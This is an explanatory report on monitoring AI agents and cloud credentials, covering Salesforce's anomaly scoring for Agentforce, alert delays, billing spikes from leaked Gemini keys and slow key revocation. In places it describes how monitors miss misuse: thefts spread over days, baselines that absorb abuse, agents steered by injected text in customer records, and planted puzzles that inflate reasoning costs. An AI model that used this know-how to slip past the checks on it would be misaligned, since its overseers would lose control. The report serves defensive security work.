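An alert threshold of 3 would be about 208 rows a day, so her account is far above it. The same calculation works for an agent.

Emma's account triggers three other alerts by opening company-wide lists instead of her own, making 11 requests in under a minute, and reading a type of record it has never used. The guide gives the four findings risk scores of 10, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10 and suggests combining them in a weighted sum. With equal weights, the result is 8.25.

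A high score means behaviour has changed, possibly for an innocent reason. Sales staff read more data at the end of a quarter, for example, so a baseline that ignores the calendar will raise false alarms every three months. But a theft spread over many days may stay within the usual variation. It can also gradually raise the level that counts as normal, because the system adds every session to the baseline.

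If an agent reads exactly 20 rows every day, its standard deviation is zero and the formula can't be used to calculate a score. Salesforce's sample script assigns a score of zero in that case, so its row-count check would never flag this agent, however many rows it read. A developer can avoid the problem by setting a minimum standard deviation.

### New agents and discarded features

Because a new agent has no history, Rittinghouse and Huang advise security teams to expect many false alarms during its first 14 days. They also advise warning analysts, who may stop trusting the system if they spend those days chasing harmless alerts. An agent used only for a two-week sales campaign would be in this period for as long as it ran.

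The baseline also includes whatever the agent did at the start, even if it should not have been doing it. If a developer gives an agent too much access and it reads salary data from its first day, reading salary data counts as normal for that agent. When an agent's job changes, legitimate work can be flagged as unusual. Salesforce's guide recommends resetting a person's baseline when their role changes, and an agent with new instructions would presumably need the same. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a vendor's survey in which many teams struggled to establish what normal agent activity is.

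The team built a feature that scored the complexity of database queries, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. The feature failed because the agent writes the queries in Agentforce, and the score mostly reflected how a company had designed its agent. Rittinghouse and Huang got better signals from counting calls and measuring how often an agent used sensitive data. They also switched from combining several tables of log data for each query to using a single table, which cut the time to retrain the model to a third of what it had been.

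They recommend measuring how much each feature helps to predict abuse and keeping the smallest set that works well enough. This requires known cases of abuse, so a team without confirmed attacks has to create its own.

The scoring method is also deliberately simple. For each alert, a language model explains in plain English why the session was unusual, and the team gave up some possible accuracy so that this explanation would match what the detector had calculated.

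### Linking the user, the agent and the action

Early in the project, the team found a gap in Salesforce's own telemetry. Engineering logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent was behind it. Such logs may be enough for a developer who wants to know why a query failed, but they cannot be used to build a baseline, because a query with no known agent cannot be counted in any agent's history.

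The remedy was to have engineers write structured events (log entries with fixed fields) that identify the user, the agent and the action. The record of Maria's stolen invoices had these in its user, agent and tool fields.

If the log shows a sudden rise in the number of customer records that agents read, an investigator can use the three linked fields to see where the rise comes from.

| Pattern in the linked records | Likely explanation | Sensible first step |
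|---|---|---|
| One user reads far more than usual through several agents, while the agents' other users behave normally | Someone has stolen the user's account, or the user is misusing it | Suspend the user's sessions |
| One agent reads far more than usual for many different users | Someone has changed the agent, or injected text is steering it | Suspend the agent |
| Most users and agents in the organisation read more than usual | A seasonal peak or a new business process | Ask the customer |

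Without the link, all three would look like the same increase in queries, and the security team would have to either do nothing or shut off access for everyone.

Microsoft's monitoring starts with the agent's identity. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) explains that each managed agent gets an entry in the company's directory, with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. This distinguishes one agent from another, but hundreds of employees may share an agent, so the record of each action must also show who requested it.

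The difficulty persists. The abstract for a related May 2026 talk, *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), lists gaps in logs and the attribution of actions among the common problems in monitoring agents.

### A delay of 12 to 24 hours

In the version presented in March, the system built its baselines overnight and scored sessions in batches. Detection took 12 to 24 hours.

Data can leave Salesforce much faster than that. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of a data theft from its own Salesforce account. On 17 August 2025, an attacker with a stolen credential used a script, not an Agentforce agent, to bulk export the text of Cloudflare's support cases. The export ran from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18, a total of 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so it could have run more than 200 times in 12 hours.

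A slow detector may still help when the attacker takes time to prepare. The intruder at Cloudflare first logged in on 12 August and over the next two days listed the types of record, counted accounts and users, and studied how the support team worked. A daily check that flagged those queries could have warned Cloudflare before the bulk export. An injected instruction gives less warning, because an agent already set up to query the database can read and send the data in a single session.

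Rittinghouse and Huang planned to keep the baselines in fast storage and score sessions as they ran. If a session scored high enough to count as "statistically impossible", the system would end the session, revoke its token or lock the agent without waiting for an analyst.

Later statements from Salesforce are more cautious about automatic action. In *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed*, the company's deputy security chief, Kelly McCracken, wants a person to trigger anything that could cause an outage. That principle would rule out automatically locking an agent that answers all of a company's support requests, though it would probably allow automatically ending one suspicious session. The article describes Agentforce's controls as covering what agents execute as well as what users write, but it gives no new detection time.

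Salesforce's anomaly alerts for customers can also take hours, and its guide warns that they cannot block anything in real time. For immediate protection, the guide recommends fixed rules, such as blocking any request for a list above a set size. But the limit has to be high enough to allow the largest legitimate request.

### What 30 alerts a day can show

Thirty alerts for 1.8 million prompts is one alert per 60,000 prompts, which is good evidence that a security team can keep up with the alerts. The low count also limits the number of false alarms. Even if every alert were false and concerned a different agent, the system would wrongly flag fewer than 30 of 12,000 agents in a day, or less than 0.25%.

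The ratio contains no information about missed attacks. Suppose attackers misuse 20 agents on one day, and two detectors each raise 30 alerts.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 30 | 30 |
| Misused agents flagged | 18 | 2 |
| False alarms | 12 | 28 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 90% |

Both have the same ratio of prompts to alerts. The number of alerts is also partly a choice, and Rittinghouse and Huang recommend simulating different settings and tuning the detector until it produces the volume the team wants. Raising the threshold always reduces the workload, but it can only increase misses.

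In March, the team was still setting up a process for recording whether past alerts had been correct. The team could use those records to calculate the detector's precision, but not to find attacks that never caused an alert.

#### Planting attacks

Measuring how many attacks a detector misses requires planting attacks. Salesforce planned to have one team attack agents in a controlled environment while another tuned the detector to catch the attacks. Customers would get automatic containment only after the detector passed this test.

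Suppose the testers carry out 100 attacks and the system flags 80. The measured miss rate is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 13% to 29% for attacks of the same kind. The testers know when each attack began, so they can also calculate time-to-detect.

The result depends on which attacks the testers plant. Using only bulk exports would overstate how well a detector that counts rows works, so testers should also include thefts of a few sensitive records and attacks on agents less than 14 days old. The attacks should pass through the ordinary logging system, because an action that never reaches the log also counts as a miss. Testers also need to remove the planted sessions from the baselines afterwards, or the detector will learn them as normal behaviour.

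The final score should come from a separate set of attacks kept secret from the detector's developers, as in Apollo Research's test of Claude Code's classifier. Salesforce runs its own business on Agentforce, so it can run these tests without using customers' data.

### What reading the content adds

Some harmful acts hardly change an agent's behaviour. If a customer's agent persuades a bank's agent to reveal the balance of someone else's account, the bank's agent reads one record, as it does all day, so the only clear sign of misuse is the wording of the request.

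Injected text can also be present long before an agent acts on it. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported that researchers had steered an Agentforce agent with text planted in a customer record. Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August. A content scanner may find such text as soon as it arrives, but a behavioural monitor has nothing to score until the agent runs a query, which may itself look ordinary. Datadog found that it had to connect prompts, retrieved content, model responses and tool calls to trace how a request led to an action. It also found that reading the whole session can expose instructions hidden in documents and tool results.

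Salesforce itself has built a detector that reads messages. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, December 2026) introduced A2X Guard for conversations between a company's agents and outside ones, such as a shopper's personal assistant. A specially trained model scores each message for 17 kinds of risk, based on the conversation so far and the company's written policies. Depending on the company's settings, the guard passes the message, holds it for human review or blocks it.

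Joseph and colleagues tested it on 391 conversations with 5,212 messages and 1,608 labelled policy violations. Because of the labels, they could count misses directly.

| | A2X Guard | General-purpose model (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 75% | 79% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 21% |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 2.3% | about 33% |
| Time per message | 43 or 68 milliseconds, depending on the model's size | about 800 milliseconds |

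A2X Guard can stop a message before the company's agent acts on it, which an overnight batch cannot do. But at a false-positive rate of 2.3%, it would raise about 41,000 false alarms a day on Agentforce's 1.8 million harmless daily messages. The comparison with behavioural scoring is rough, because the guard looks for many minor policy violations and a company can let it block messages without involving an analyst. Still, no security team could review that many alarms, so behavioural scoring remains the more practical way to choose a few cases for people to investigate.

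A company can use the content of prompts without letting people read them. Agentforce already includes automatic toxicity detection, according to Salesforce's *Secure Agentforce with Trusted Services*. In his May talk, Huang described a proof of concept that adds scores from toxicity and injection detectors to the behavioural analysis, alongside data access and network addresses. An analyst could then learn that a session had both a high injection score and an unusual query without reading the prompt.

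Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, released as a public beta in November 2026, goes further. Customers keep their conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, and automated monitors check them there for harmful patterns across several requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot review the conversations, and that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team receives the alerts and can check them against the stored conversations, which Salesforce's analysts may not do.

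## A €54,000 Gemini bill in 13 hours: cost alerts that came too late

Every model call costs money, so a deployer can also look for misuse in the bill without reading prompts. This helps only if the cost figures arrive in time. In 2026, a development team with a budget alert set at €80 ran up a bill of more than €54,000 for Google's Gemini models in 13 hours.

The details come from a post by the customer, zanbezi, on Google's developer forum, *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*. For over a year, the team had used its project on Firebase, Google's platform for building web and mobile apps, only to log users in. The team then added a small feature that writes text from a prompt and turned on the Firebase service that connects apps to Gemini.

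The project had a browser key, which is an API key placed in a web page's code, where any visitor can read it. Google uses the key to identify which project a request belongs to and whom to bill. The team's key had no restriction on which Google services it could call. Shortly after the change, automated traffic unrelated to the app's users began calling Gemini overnight.

The budget alert and a separate cost anomaly alert both arrived a few hours late. By the time the team reacted, the displayed costs had reached around €28,000. The traffic stopped when the team disabled the Gemini service and replaced its credentials, but the bill kept rising as delayed charges came in.

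Google's support staff refused to adjust the bill, classing the charges as valid because the requests came from the team's project. Logan Kilpatrick of Google then replied on the forum. He listed new spending controls, said Google was moving to stop unrestricted keys from calling Gemini, and offered to look into the case. The developer later wrote that two weeks had passed since they had emailed him the details, and asked whom else to contact, but the thread records no outcome.

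### A minute to the threshold, hours to the alert

The average rate of spending follows from the total.

€54,000 ÷ 13 hours ≈ €4,150 an hour ≈ €69 a minute

At that rate, spending passed the team's €80 threshold after about 70 seconds. Each ten minutes of delay cost about €690, and an alert three hours late would have arrived after about €12,500 of spending. A lower threshold would hardly have helped, since setting the alert at €8 would have gained the team only one minute.

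The figure on the screen was too low because Google had not yet processed the latest usage.

Cost not yet shown ≈ rate of spending × reporting delay

The gap between €28,000 and €54,000 equals a little over six hours of spending at the average rate. Some of it may have built up between the team's first look and the shutdown, but the developer attributes it to late reporting. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a relative of the owners of a Brazilian tyre shop describes a $14,000 bill and says the billing data took ten hours to appear. With a ten-hour delay and a steady rate, the €54,000 team would have seen only about €12,500 at the end of the 13 hours. Anyone who finds such a spike should therefore cut off access before working out the total, especially as a deleted key can keep working for a while.

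### Similar bills

Several other customers described the same pattern in 2026. A South Korean startup posted its case as *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours*. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reported on three developers in Mexico. For *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, Johnson (2026) interviewed Rod Danan, who runs the interview-preparation company Prentus.

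| Customer | Earlier use | Charge | Period | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean startup | No Gemini use | Over $67,000 | 19 hours | First appeal refused; review pending on 23 May |
| Mexican developers | About $180 a month | $82,314 | 48 hours | No adjustment offered |
| Prentus | Under $50 a month, for Google Maps | $10,138 | Minutes after the first email about charges | Refunded after the article appeared |

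These are mostly the victims' own accounts, and people seldom post about ordinary bills, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes a finding from investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that criminals with stolen access had run up more than $100,000 in a single day at some organisations. That is also about $69 a minute. Some of these criminals resell the access, and some victims' charges reached $1 million before anyone revoked it.

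Danan had published his key on Google's advice, though Google told Johnson that most such incidents begin with customers leaking their credentials, for example in public code. According to Joe Leon of the security company Truffle Security, Google had long told customers to put Maps keys in their web pages, and about three years ago began letting the same keys call Gemini. Publishing a key had been harmless before that change, but afterward someone who copied it could run up charges for its owner.

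The Mexican developers argued that a jump from $180 to $82,000 is obvious abuse, and that providers should halt such usage until the customer confirms it. One reader replied that a new product launch can look the same. A provider that sees only the spending cannot reliably tell abuse from a launch, and stopping a successful launch would also do harm. Customers usually know what they can afford, which is a reason to let them set a limit in advance.

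### Alerts, rate limits, caps and prepayment

Of the four controls for runaway spending, only an alert lets the requests continue. The last column estimates how each would have affected the team's €54,000 bill, assuming a constant average rate of spending.

| Control | What happens at the limit | Likely cost to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at €80 | Someone receives a message | €54,000, because the message came hours late |
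| Rate limit of 20 requests a minute | The provider refuses further requests until the next minute | €780, if each request costs €0.05 |
| Monthly spend cap of €80 | The provider refuses new requests for the rest of the month | About €770, if the cap takes ten minutes to act |
| Prepaid balance of €80, without automatic top-up | The provider refuses requests until the customer buys more credit | About €770, with the same delay |

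A rate limit acts quickly because the provider only has to count requests or tokens. But these counts track spending poorly, since a generated video costs far more than a line of text. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, notes that even a five-word prompt can set off expensive operations. If each request in the table cost €0.50, the total under the rate limit would rise to €7,800.

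#### Google's caps

Google introduced most of its limits during 2026. On 16 March, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly spending caps that customers can set for each project. The caps take about ten minutes to act, and customers pay for any usage in the meantime. Google also began moving new customers to prepayment that month.

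Google also sets its own monthly cap on the whole billing account. According to Google's *Billing*, the cap is $250 for new paying customers, $2,000 at the next tier and between $20,000 and $100,000 or more at the top. Accounts move up automatically, and reach the top tier once they have paid $1,000 in total and 30 days have passed since the first payment. One customer Johnson interviewed had relied on a $250 cap that Google could raise this way.

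At the pace of the €54,000 case, ignoring exchange rates, spending would reach $20,000 in almost five hours and $100,000 in a full day. An established customer that relies on this cap alone therefore has little protection against an overnight attack. Google has kept the automatic increases despite the complaints.

In July, Google Cloud introduced a preview of spend caps in its general billing system, along with earlier anomaly alerts for AI services. InfoQ reported in *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) that the caps became generally available in November. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services qualify, including the Gemini API.

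These caps work faster than the ordinary bill because they use estimates, which need only the usage and the list price. A final cost also includes the customer's discounts and credits, and can take more than 24 hours to appear. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that enforcement is still not immediate, that requests already running will finish, and that the customer pays for the overrun. It recommends setting the cap slightly below the most the customer can afford.

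Overrun ≈ rate of spending × enforcement delay + cost of requests still running

The size of the overrun depends on how fast the money is spent. In ten minutes, a normal workload of €1 a minute would exceed a cap by about €10, while the traffic in the €54,000 case would have exceeded an €80 cap by more than eight times its value. Even then, the bill would have been far smaller than without a cap.

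Prepayment has a similar gap because Google can take minutes to deduct costs from the balance. A burst of requests can therefore push the balance below zero, and Google takes the difference from the next purchase. In *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?*, a forum user explains that this can happen with batch jobs, which submit many requests at once. Automatic top-up weakens the protection further by refilling the balance from the customer's card, though customers can set a monthly limit on these top-ups.

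Prepaid credit and monthly limits that rise with payment history were already common outside Google. OpenAI and Anthropic had both by 2025, and Anthropic also let customers set a limit for each workspace, a separate area for one team or project. Torii, which sells software for managing subscriptions, points out that vendors apply caps to the things they bill, such as a project, a key or an organisation. A company with agents from three vendors has to add up the spending itself, and none of these caps can stop one employee's runaway task without also stopping everything else on the same project or key.

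#### The cost of stopping

A cap can turn an expensive attack into an outage, because an attacker who uses up the month's budget on the third day also cuts off the app's real users. When an account reaches Google's own tier cap, Google pauses Gemini for every project on that account until the next month. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, objected to the tier caps for this reason and asked why Google could not simply let customers pay.

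The objection has force for a business that earns money from each request, because a day's outage may cost more than the overrun. A deployer can confine an outage to one product by putting each product in its own project with its own cap. The deployer also needs to find the cause before restoring service. If a customer manually lifts a Google Cloud cap, it will not take effect again that month unless the customer also raises the amount.

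### Metering each call

A deployer can avoid the billing delay by calculating the cost itself. The model's response to each call includes the token counts, and the harness can look up the price.

Cost of a call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Some providers add other charges. Google, for example, also bills for cached input, which is text it stores for later calls to reuse, and for how long it stores that text. The harness adds the cost of each call to running totals for the user, the agent and the task, and checks those totals against their limits before making the next call.

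The harness can't measure the length of an answer before making the call. But it can count the input tokens, which Google lets customers do for free, and set a maximum output length. From these two numbers it can calculate the call's maximum cost.

Suppose Maria's mailbox assistant has a $0.50 budget for one task and has already spent $0.46. The next call has 8,000 input tokens. Prices are still $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

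| Step | Cost of the call | Total for the task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check with up to 2,000 output tokens | $0.024 + $0.030 = $0.054 | $0.514 | Refuse |
| Check with up to 1,000 output tokens | $0.024 + $0.015 = $0.039 | $0.499 | Allow |
| Record the actual use, 400 output tokens | $0.024 + $0.006 = $0.030 | $0.490 | Keep $0.010 for later calls |

The harness has to reserve the $0.039 before it makes the call, then release what the call doesn't use. Otherwise, an agent that starts ten such calls at once could pass ten checks against the same $0.46, and the task could cost $0.85.

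When the budget runs out, the harness can stop the task or ask a person for more. Stopping halfway is risky because the agent may have moved some files but not others. A warning at 80% of the limit would give the agent a chance to finish cleanly.

#### Calls that bypass the application

The meter counts only calls that pass through the harness, so even a perfect meter inside the application would have missed the charges in two reported cases. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges via Firebase API key*, a customer reports about CA$2,918 in charges during a period when the application's own logs contained no Gemini calls. In *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a developer found that someone had copied a key from the app's web code and used it to call Google directly.

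Deployers can look for use of a key outside the application by comparing the provider's usage records with the application's own meter, much as they would reconcile logs to find missing entries. If the provider records $500 of usage and the meter records $100, someone may be using the key elsewhere. The comparison has to wait for the provider's figures, so it cannot replace a spending cap. Keeping the key on the deployer's server, as Kilpatrick advises, removes the easiest way to copy it and makes the application's users go through the meter.

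### Runaway costs without a stolen key

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for LLM applications. The category covers applications that allow excessive, uncontrolled use of a model, which can lead to outages and large bills. The use may come from an attacker, an ordinary user or a fault in the application.

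An agent loop is expensive because the harness usually sends the whole conversation again with every model call. If the first call has 5,000 input tokens and each step adds 1,000, then the total for *n* calls is:

Total input tokens = 5,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Ten calls use 95,000 input tokens and cost about $0.29. A hundred calls use 5.45 million and cost about $16.35, so ten times as many calls cost 57 times as much. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but the total still grows faster than the number of calls. Under Zhang and colleagues' example limit of 100,000 tokens, the harness would stop this agent at the eleventh call.

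Retries can keep such a loop going while the model's error monitor shows no errors. Google does not charge for requests that fail with a server error. But if a tool keeps failing and the model keeps returning an instruction to retry, every model call succeeds, and the deployer pays for each one.

*I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes a runaway bill that involved no attacker and no agent loop. Steven Yue, a developer, had a demonstration website on which Gemini generated a new page, with new links, each time someone opened it. In August he noticed a $600 charge on his credit card statement. The usage graph showed about $20 a day throughout July, and his hosting logs showed constant traffic from one address, which belonged to the crawler Google uses to index pages for search. Every visit the crawler made to the site produced new links for it to follow.

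The kind of budget alert that failed in the €54,000 case would have worked well here, because the money was lost slowly. At $20 a day, spending would have reached an $80 alert threshold after four days, and a delay of several hours would have cost only a few dollars. Tracking costs by visitor would also have revealed the cause, and a limit of $1 per visitor per day would have kept the crawler's July cost to $31.

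Attackers can also inflate costs without an API key by planting text that a model will read. Kumar, Roh and colleagues tested this in *OverThink* (2025) on reasoning models, which generate hidden working before they answer. They placed unrelated puzzles in documents that an application might retrieve. The models used up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens as usual and still gave suitable answers to the user's question. A user would notice at most a slower reply, but a meter would show a sharp rise in output tokens. Capping output tokens per call would limit the cost, though it might also cut off answers to difficult but legitimate questions.

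### Cost as a sign of an integrity failure

Rising cost is an early sign of failures that consume tokens from the first minute, such as a stolen key, an agent loop or a planted puzzle. With a stolen key or an agent loop, the deployer loses money for as long as the failure lasts, so the cost also measures the damage.

The theft of Maria's invoices added one model call, which cost $0.0205. Suppose requests to the mailbox assistant cost $0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.02. The theft would raise the cost of an average request by about one standard deviation, well below an alert threshold of three. If the deployer lowered the threshold to one, and costs followed a normal distribution, the monitor would flag about 16% of harmless requests. ShadowLeak would be just as hard to find this way, because opening one more web page adds very little to the cost of a long research task.

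Larger thefts may show up in token counts but barely change the bill. In Salesforce's invented example, an account that normally reads 99 rows a day suddenly reads 4,151. If an agent read those rows into a model's input at 50 tokens each, its input would rise 42-fold, from about 5,000 tokens to 208,000, but would still cost only $0.62. A deployer looking for data theft should therefore compare tokens per session with what is normal for that agent, and use the monthly budget to catch runaway bills. Neither check would detect a script that exports the records directly, as at Cloudflare, because the script doesn't call a model.

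## Google API keys and Drift tokens: how long revocation takes

After a deployer notices that someone is misusing a credential, the deployer must still make every server reject it. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured this delay for the security company Aikido and found that a deleted key could keep working for nearly 23 minutes. Detection can take far longer. In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat product, to copy companies' Salesforce data, and twelve days passed before anyone revoked the tokens.

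### From the first misuse to the last request

The clock times in the earlier examples of Maria's mailbox assistant fit together into one incident.

| Time | Event | Time since the previous event | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | The invoices leave | – | – |
| 11:44 | The first alert arrives | 150 minutes | Time-to-detect |
| 12:00 | The security team decides to withdraw the assistant's access | 16 minutes | Neither |
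| 12:05 | An administrator deletes the token | 5 minutes | Time-to-revoke |
| 12:23 | The mail server accepts the last request | 18 minutes | Time-to-revoke |

Detection takes 150 of the 189 minutes, and revocation takes 23. Neither measurement includes the 16 minutes between the alert and the decision, so a deployer should record them separately. In that time, someone has to read the alert, judge whether it is a false alarm and work out what will break if they revoke the credential.

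Leon measured only the last step, the time from the deletion to the final accepted request, which he calls the revocation window. Its length depends on the service that checks the credential, and the deployer can do little to shorten it.

### Aikido's measurement

Leon ran ten trials over two days. In each one he created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until several minutes had passed without Google accepting one. The time from deletion to the last accepted request ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16.

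The share of requests that Google accepted fell unevenly after the key was deleted. After one minute, it was 79% in one trial and 5% in another. Leon attributes this to deletions spreading gradually across Google's servers, since a server that has not yet received the deletion still accepts the key. Engineers call such a system eventually consistent. The design helps a worldwide service stay fast, and for most kinds of data nobody notices the lag.

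The acceptance rate also varied by region. In five further trials, Leon deleted a key and sent requests simultaneously from rented machines in Google's eastern US, western European and Southeast Asian regions. In the first minute of one trial, Google accepted 82% of the requests from the US machine, 60% from the European one and 32% from the Asian one. Over the whole window, the median was about 49% in the US and Europe and 22% in Asia. Leon could not determine the reason without access to Google's systems, because requests from a machine in Singapore do not necessarily reach a server in Singapore.

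Even the lower rate gives little protection, because an attacker can retry. If each request independently has a 22% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed about 71% of the time (1 − 0.78⁵).

Other credentials stop working much sooner.

| Credential | Time from deletion to last accepted request |
|---|---|
| Standard Google API key | Nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes |
| Newer type of Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
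| Google service account key, used by software that has its own account | About 5 seconds |

The comparison suggests that Google could revoke its standard keys faster, since all three types operate at Google's scale. Leon saw the same delay with standard keys for Maps and for BigQuery, a data-analysis service, so the fault is not specific to Gemini.

Even a delay of a few seconds can matter. Leon cites the researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who had earlier found that deleted access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) kept working for four seconds. In that time, an attacker could use the old key to create new credentials that would keep working after the old key stopped.

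Ten trials cannot establish the worst case. At 95% confidence, up to about a quarter of deletions could take longer than the longest one Leon saw. He also limited his request rate to avoid burdening Google's systems, and with more frequent requests he might have seen a deleted key work for longer. His advice that customers treat a deletion as a 30-minute operation is sensible, but the seven minutes it adds to his longest result are only a rough margin.

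#### What the console showed

When a customer deletes a key, Google's console removes it from the list and displays a message that the key "can no longer be used to make API requests". The customer cannot speed up the revocation or confirm that it has finished.

A usage graph elsewhere in the console shows accepted requests by credential, which gives a customer some evidence of whether anyone is still using the deleted key successfully. But the graph is empty both when the key has stopped working and when an attacker pauses for five minutes.

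Google gives rejected requests made with any of a project's deleted keys the same label, `apikey:UNKNOWN`. A rejected request could therefore come from the attacker or from a forgotten internal program that still uses a key deleted last year. An investigator could tell them apart if Google recorded an identifier for the deleted key with each rejected request. Google may well have this information, because customers can restore a deleted key for 30 days, according to Google Cloud's developer reference.

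#### Google's response

Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood it, Google saw the delay as a known property of the system, not a security issue. The security company Bitdefender reports that, according to Aikido, Google considered the behaviour intended and a fix infeasible. On 22 May 2026, Google reopened the report as a P0 bug, its label for the most urgent faults. It does not appear to have announced a fix since.

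Google has been moving Gemini to a different kind of key. According to a notice from Google, the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys like the one in the €54,000 case on 19 June. Google planned to reject all standard keys from September and require authorization keys, each of which belongs to a service account. These are probably the newer keys that took about a minute to revoke in Leon's test.

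It is unclear whether the September change took effect. On 29 November, *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide from Abbi Labs, a company that scans apps for leaked keys, still listed only unrestricted standard keys as rejected. Web pages also still use the older key format for Maps and Firebase, so the slow deletion remains a problem outside Gemini.

According to Google's documentation, requests made with authorization keys do not appear in the usage metrics for service accounts. A deployer who checks those metrics to see whether a leaked key is still in use could wrongly conclude that it is not.

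According to the same documentation, customers with a leaked key should create a new one, update the application and delete the old key only once the new one works. This avoids an outage but delays revocation. If the update takes 20 minutes and the revocation window another 23, the old key works for 43 minutes after the decision to replace it. At €69 a minute, the rate of loss in the €54,000 case, waiting for the update would cost about €1,400. A deployer should decide in advance which applications can go down for 20 minutes, so that nobody has to make that choice during an attack.

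### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, lets companies connect it to other services, including Salesforce. The connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another without knowing the user's password. After the company approves the connection, Drift holds an access token, which it sends with each request, and a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

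Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* relays the company's account of a Mandiant investigation. Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's systems on AWS and took customers' OAuth tokens, without having to trick the chatbot.

Google's threat analysts date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August in the main account of what followed, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesloft wrote in a notice on 20 August, "Today, we detected a security issue in the Drift application" (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2025).

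| Date in 2025 | Salesforce tokens | Email tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | First known theft of data | – |
| 9 August | – | Intruders read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Last known theft of data | – |
| 20 August | Salesloft reports the problem and, with Salesforce, revokes the tokens | – |
| 28 August | – | Google confirms the misuse and announces that it has revoked the tokens |

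Detection took about twelve days, and revocation took place on the same date, 20 August. Even if revocation took that whole day, detection would account for more than 90% of the delay. A 23-minute revocation window would have lengthened the exposure by about 0.1%. The last known theft was two days earlier, so faster revocation might not have saved any data.

An incomplete investigation can delay revocation, as it did with the Drift email tokens. Google's first report, on 26 August, repeated Salesloft's view that the campaign did not affect customers without a Salesforce connection. Two days later, Google found that the intruders had used email tokens on 9 August, 19 days earlier. It then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

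The breach was so large partly because Drift held credentials for many companies in one place. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, Google analyst Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the intruders access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Cloudflare was one of the victims, and the intruders took its support cases from Salesforce in 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

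#### Credentials inside the stolen data

Revoking the Drift tokens did not end the danger, because the intruders searched the exported data for other credentials. Customers sometimes paste passwords into support cases, for example. Larsen and colleagues saw the intruders looking for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. Each of these has to be revoked separately, and a company can only start once it knows which credentials were in the data.

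The intruders deleted the records of their query jobs but not the logs, so customers could still use them to reconstruct which data the intruders had taken. Google told customers to examine the activity of the account Drift used to connect to Salesforce.

On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. Customers who did so had little reason to search their support cases for passwords until Google's public warning six days later.

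### Leaked credentials that nobody withdraws

Many credentials keep working because their owners never delete them. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public code repositories. In July 2026, the company tested the credentials it had found with the services that issued them, and 543,699 still worked. The median working credential had been public for 784 days.

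That median is not the typical life of a leaked credential, because the count leaves out credentials their owners had already revoked. The scan also used a copy of public code from August 2025, so every credential had leaked at least eleven months before the test. The result is still strong evidence that a very large number of owners either don't know about a leak or don't act on it.

GitGuardian, which searches code for leaked credentials, has figures that better measure how often owners revoke them, because they follow a group of leaks over time. Of the valid secrets it found in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). The explanation in the title is plausible, since a key may serve a website, a nightly report and a former employee's agent, and an administrator with no record of what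 uses the key can only find out by deleting it. Logging which program uses each credential would therefore shorten the decision to revoke as well as the investigation.

### Stopping a running agent

An agent may keep acting after its credential stops working, for example if the security team revokes the mailbox assistant's access while the assistant is carrying out injected instructions.

| What may continue | Why deleting the credential is not enough | What the deployer has to do |
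|---|---|---|
| A running session | The mail server checked the credential when the session began and may not check it again | End the session and cancel any access tokens issued from the credential |
| A queued task | The server has accepted an email for delivery at 15:00, or a scheduler will start the assistant again tomorrow | Pause the queues and schedules, and inspect what is in them |
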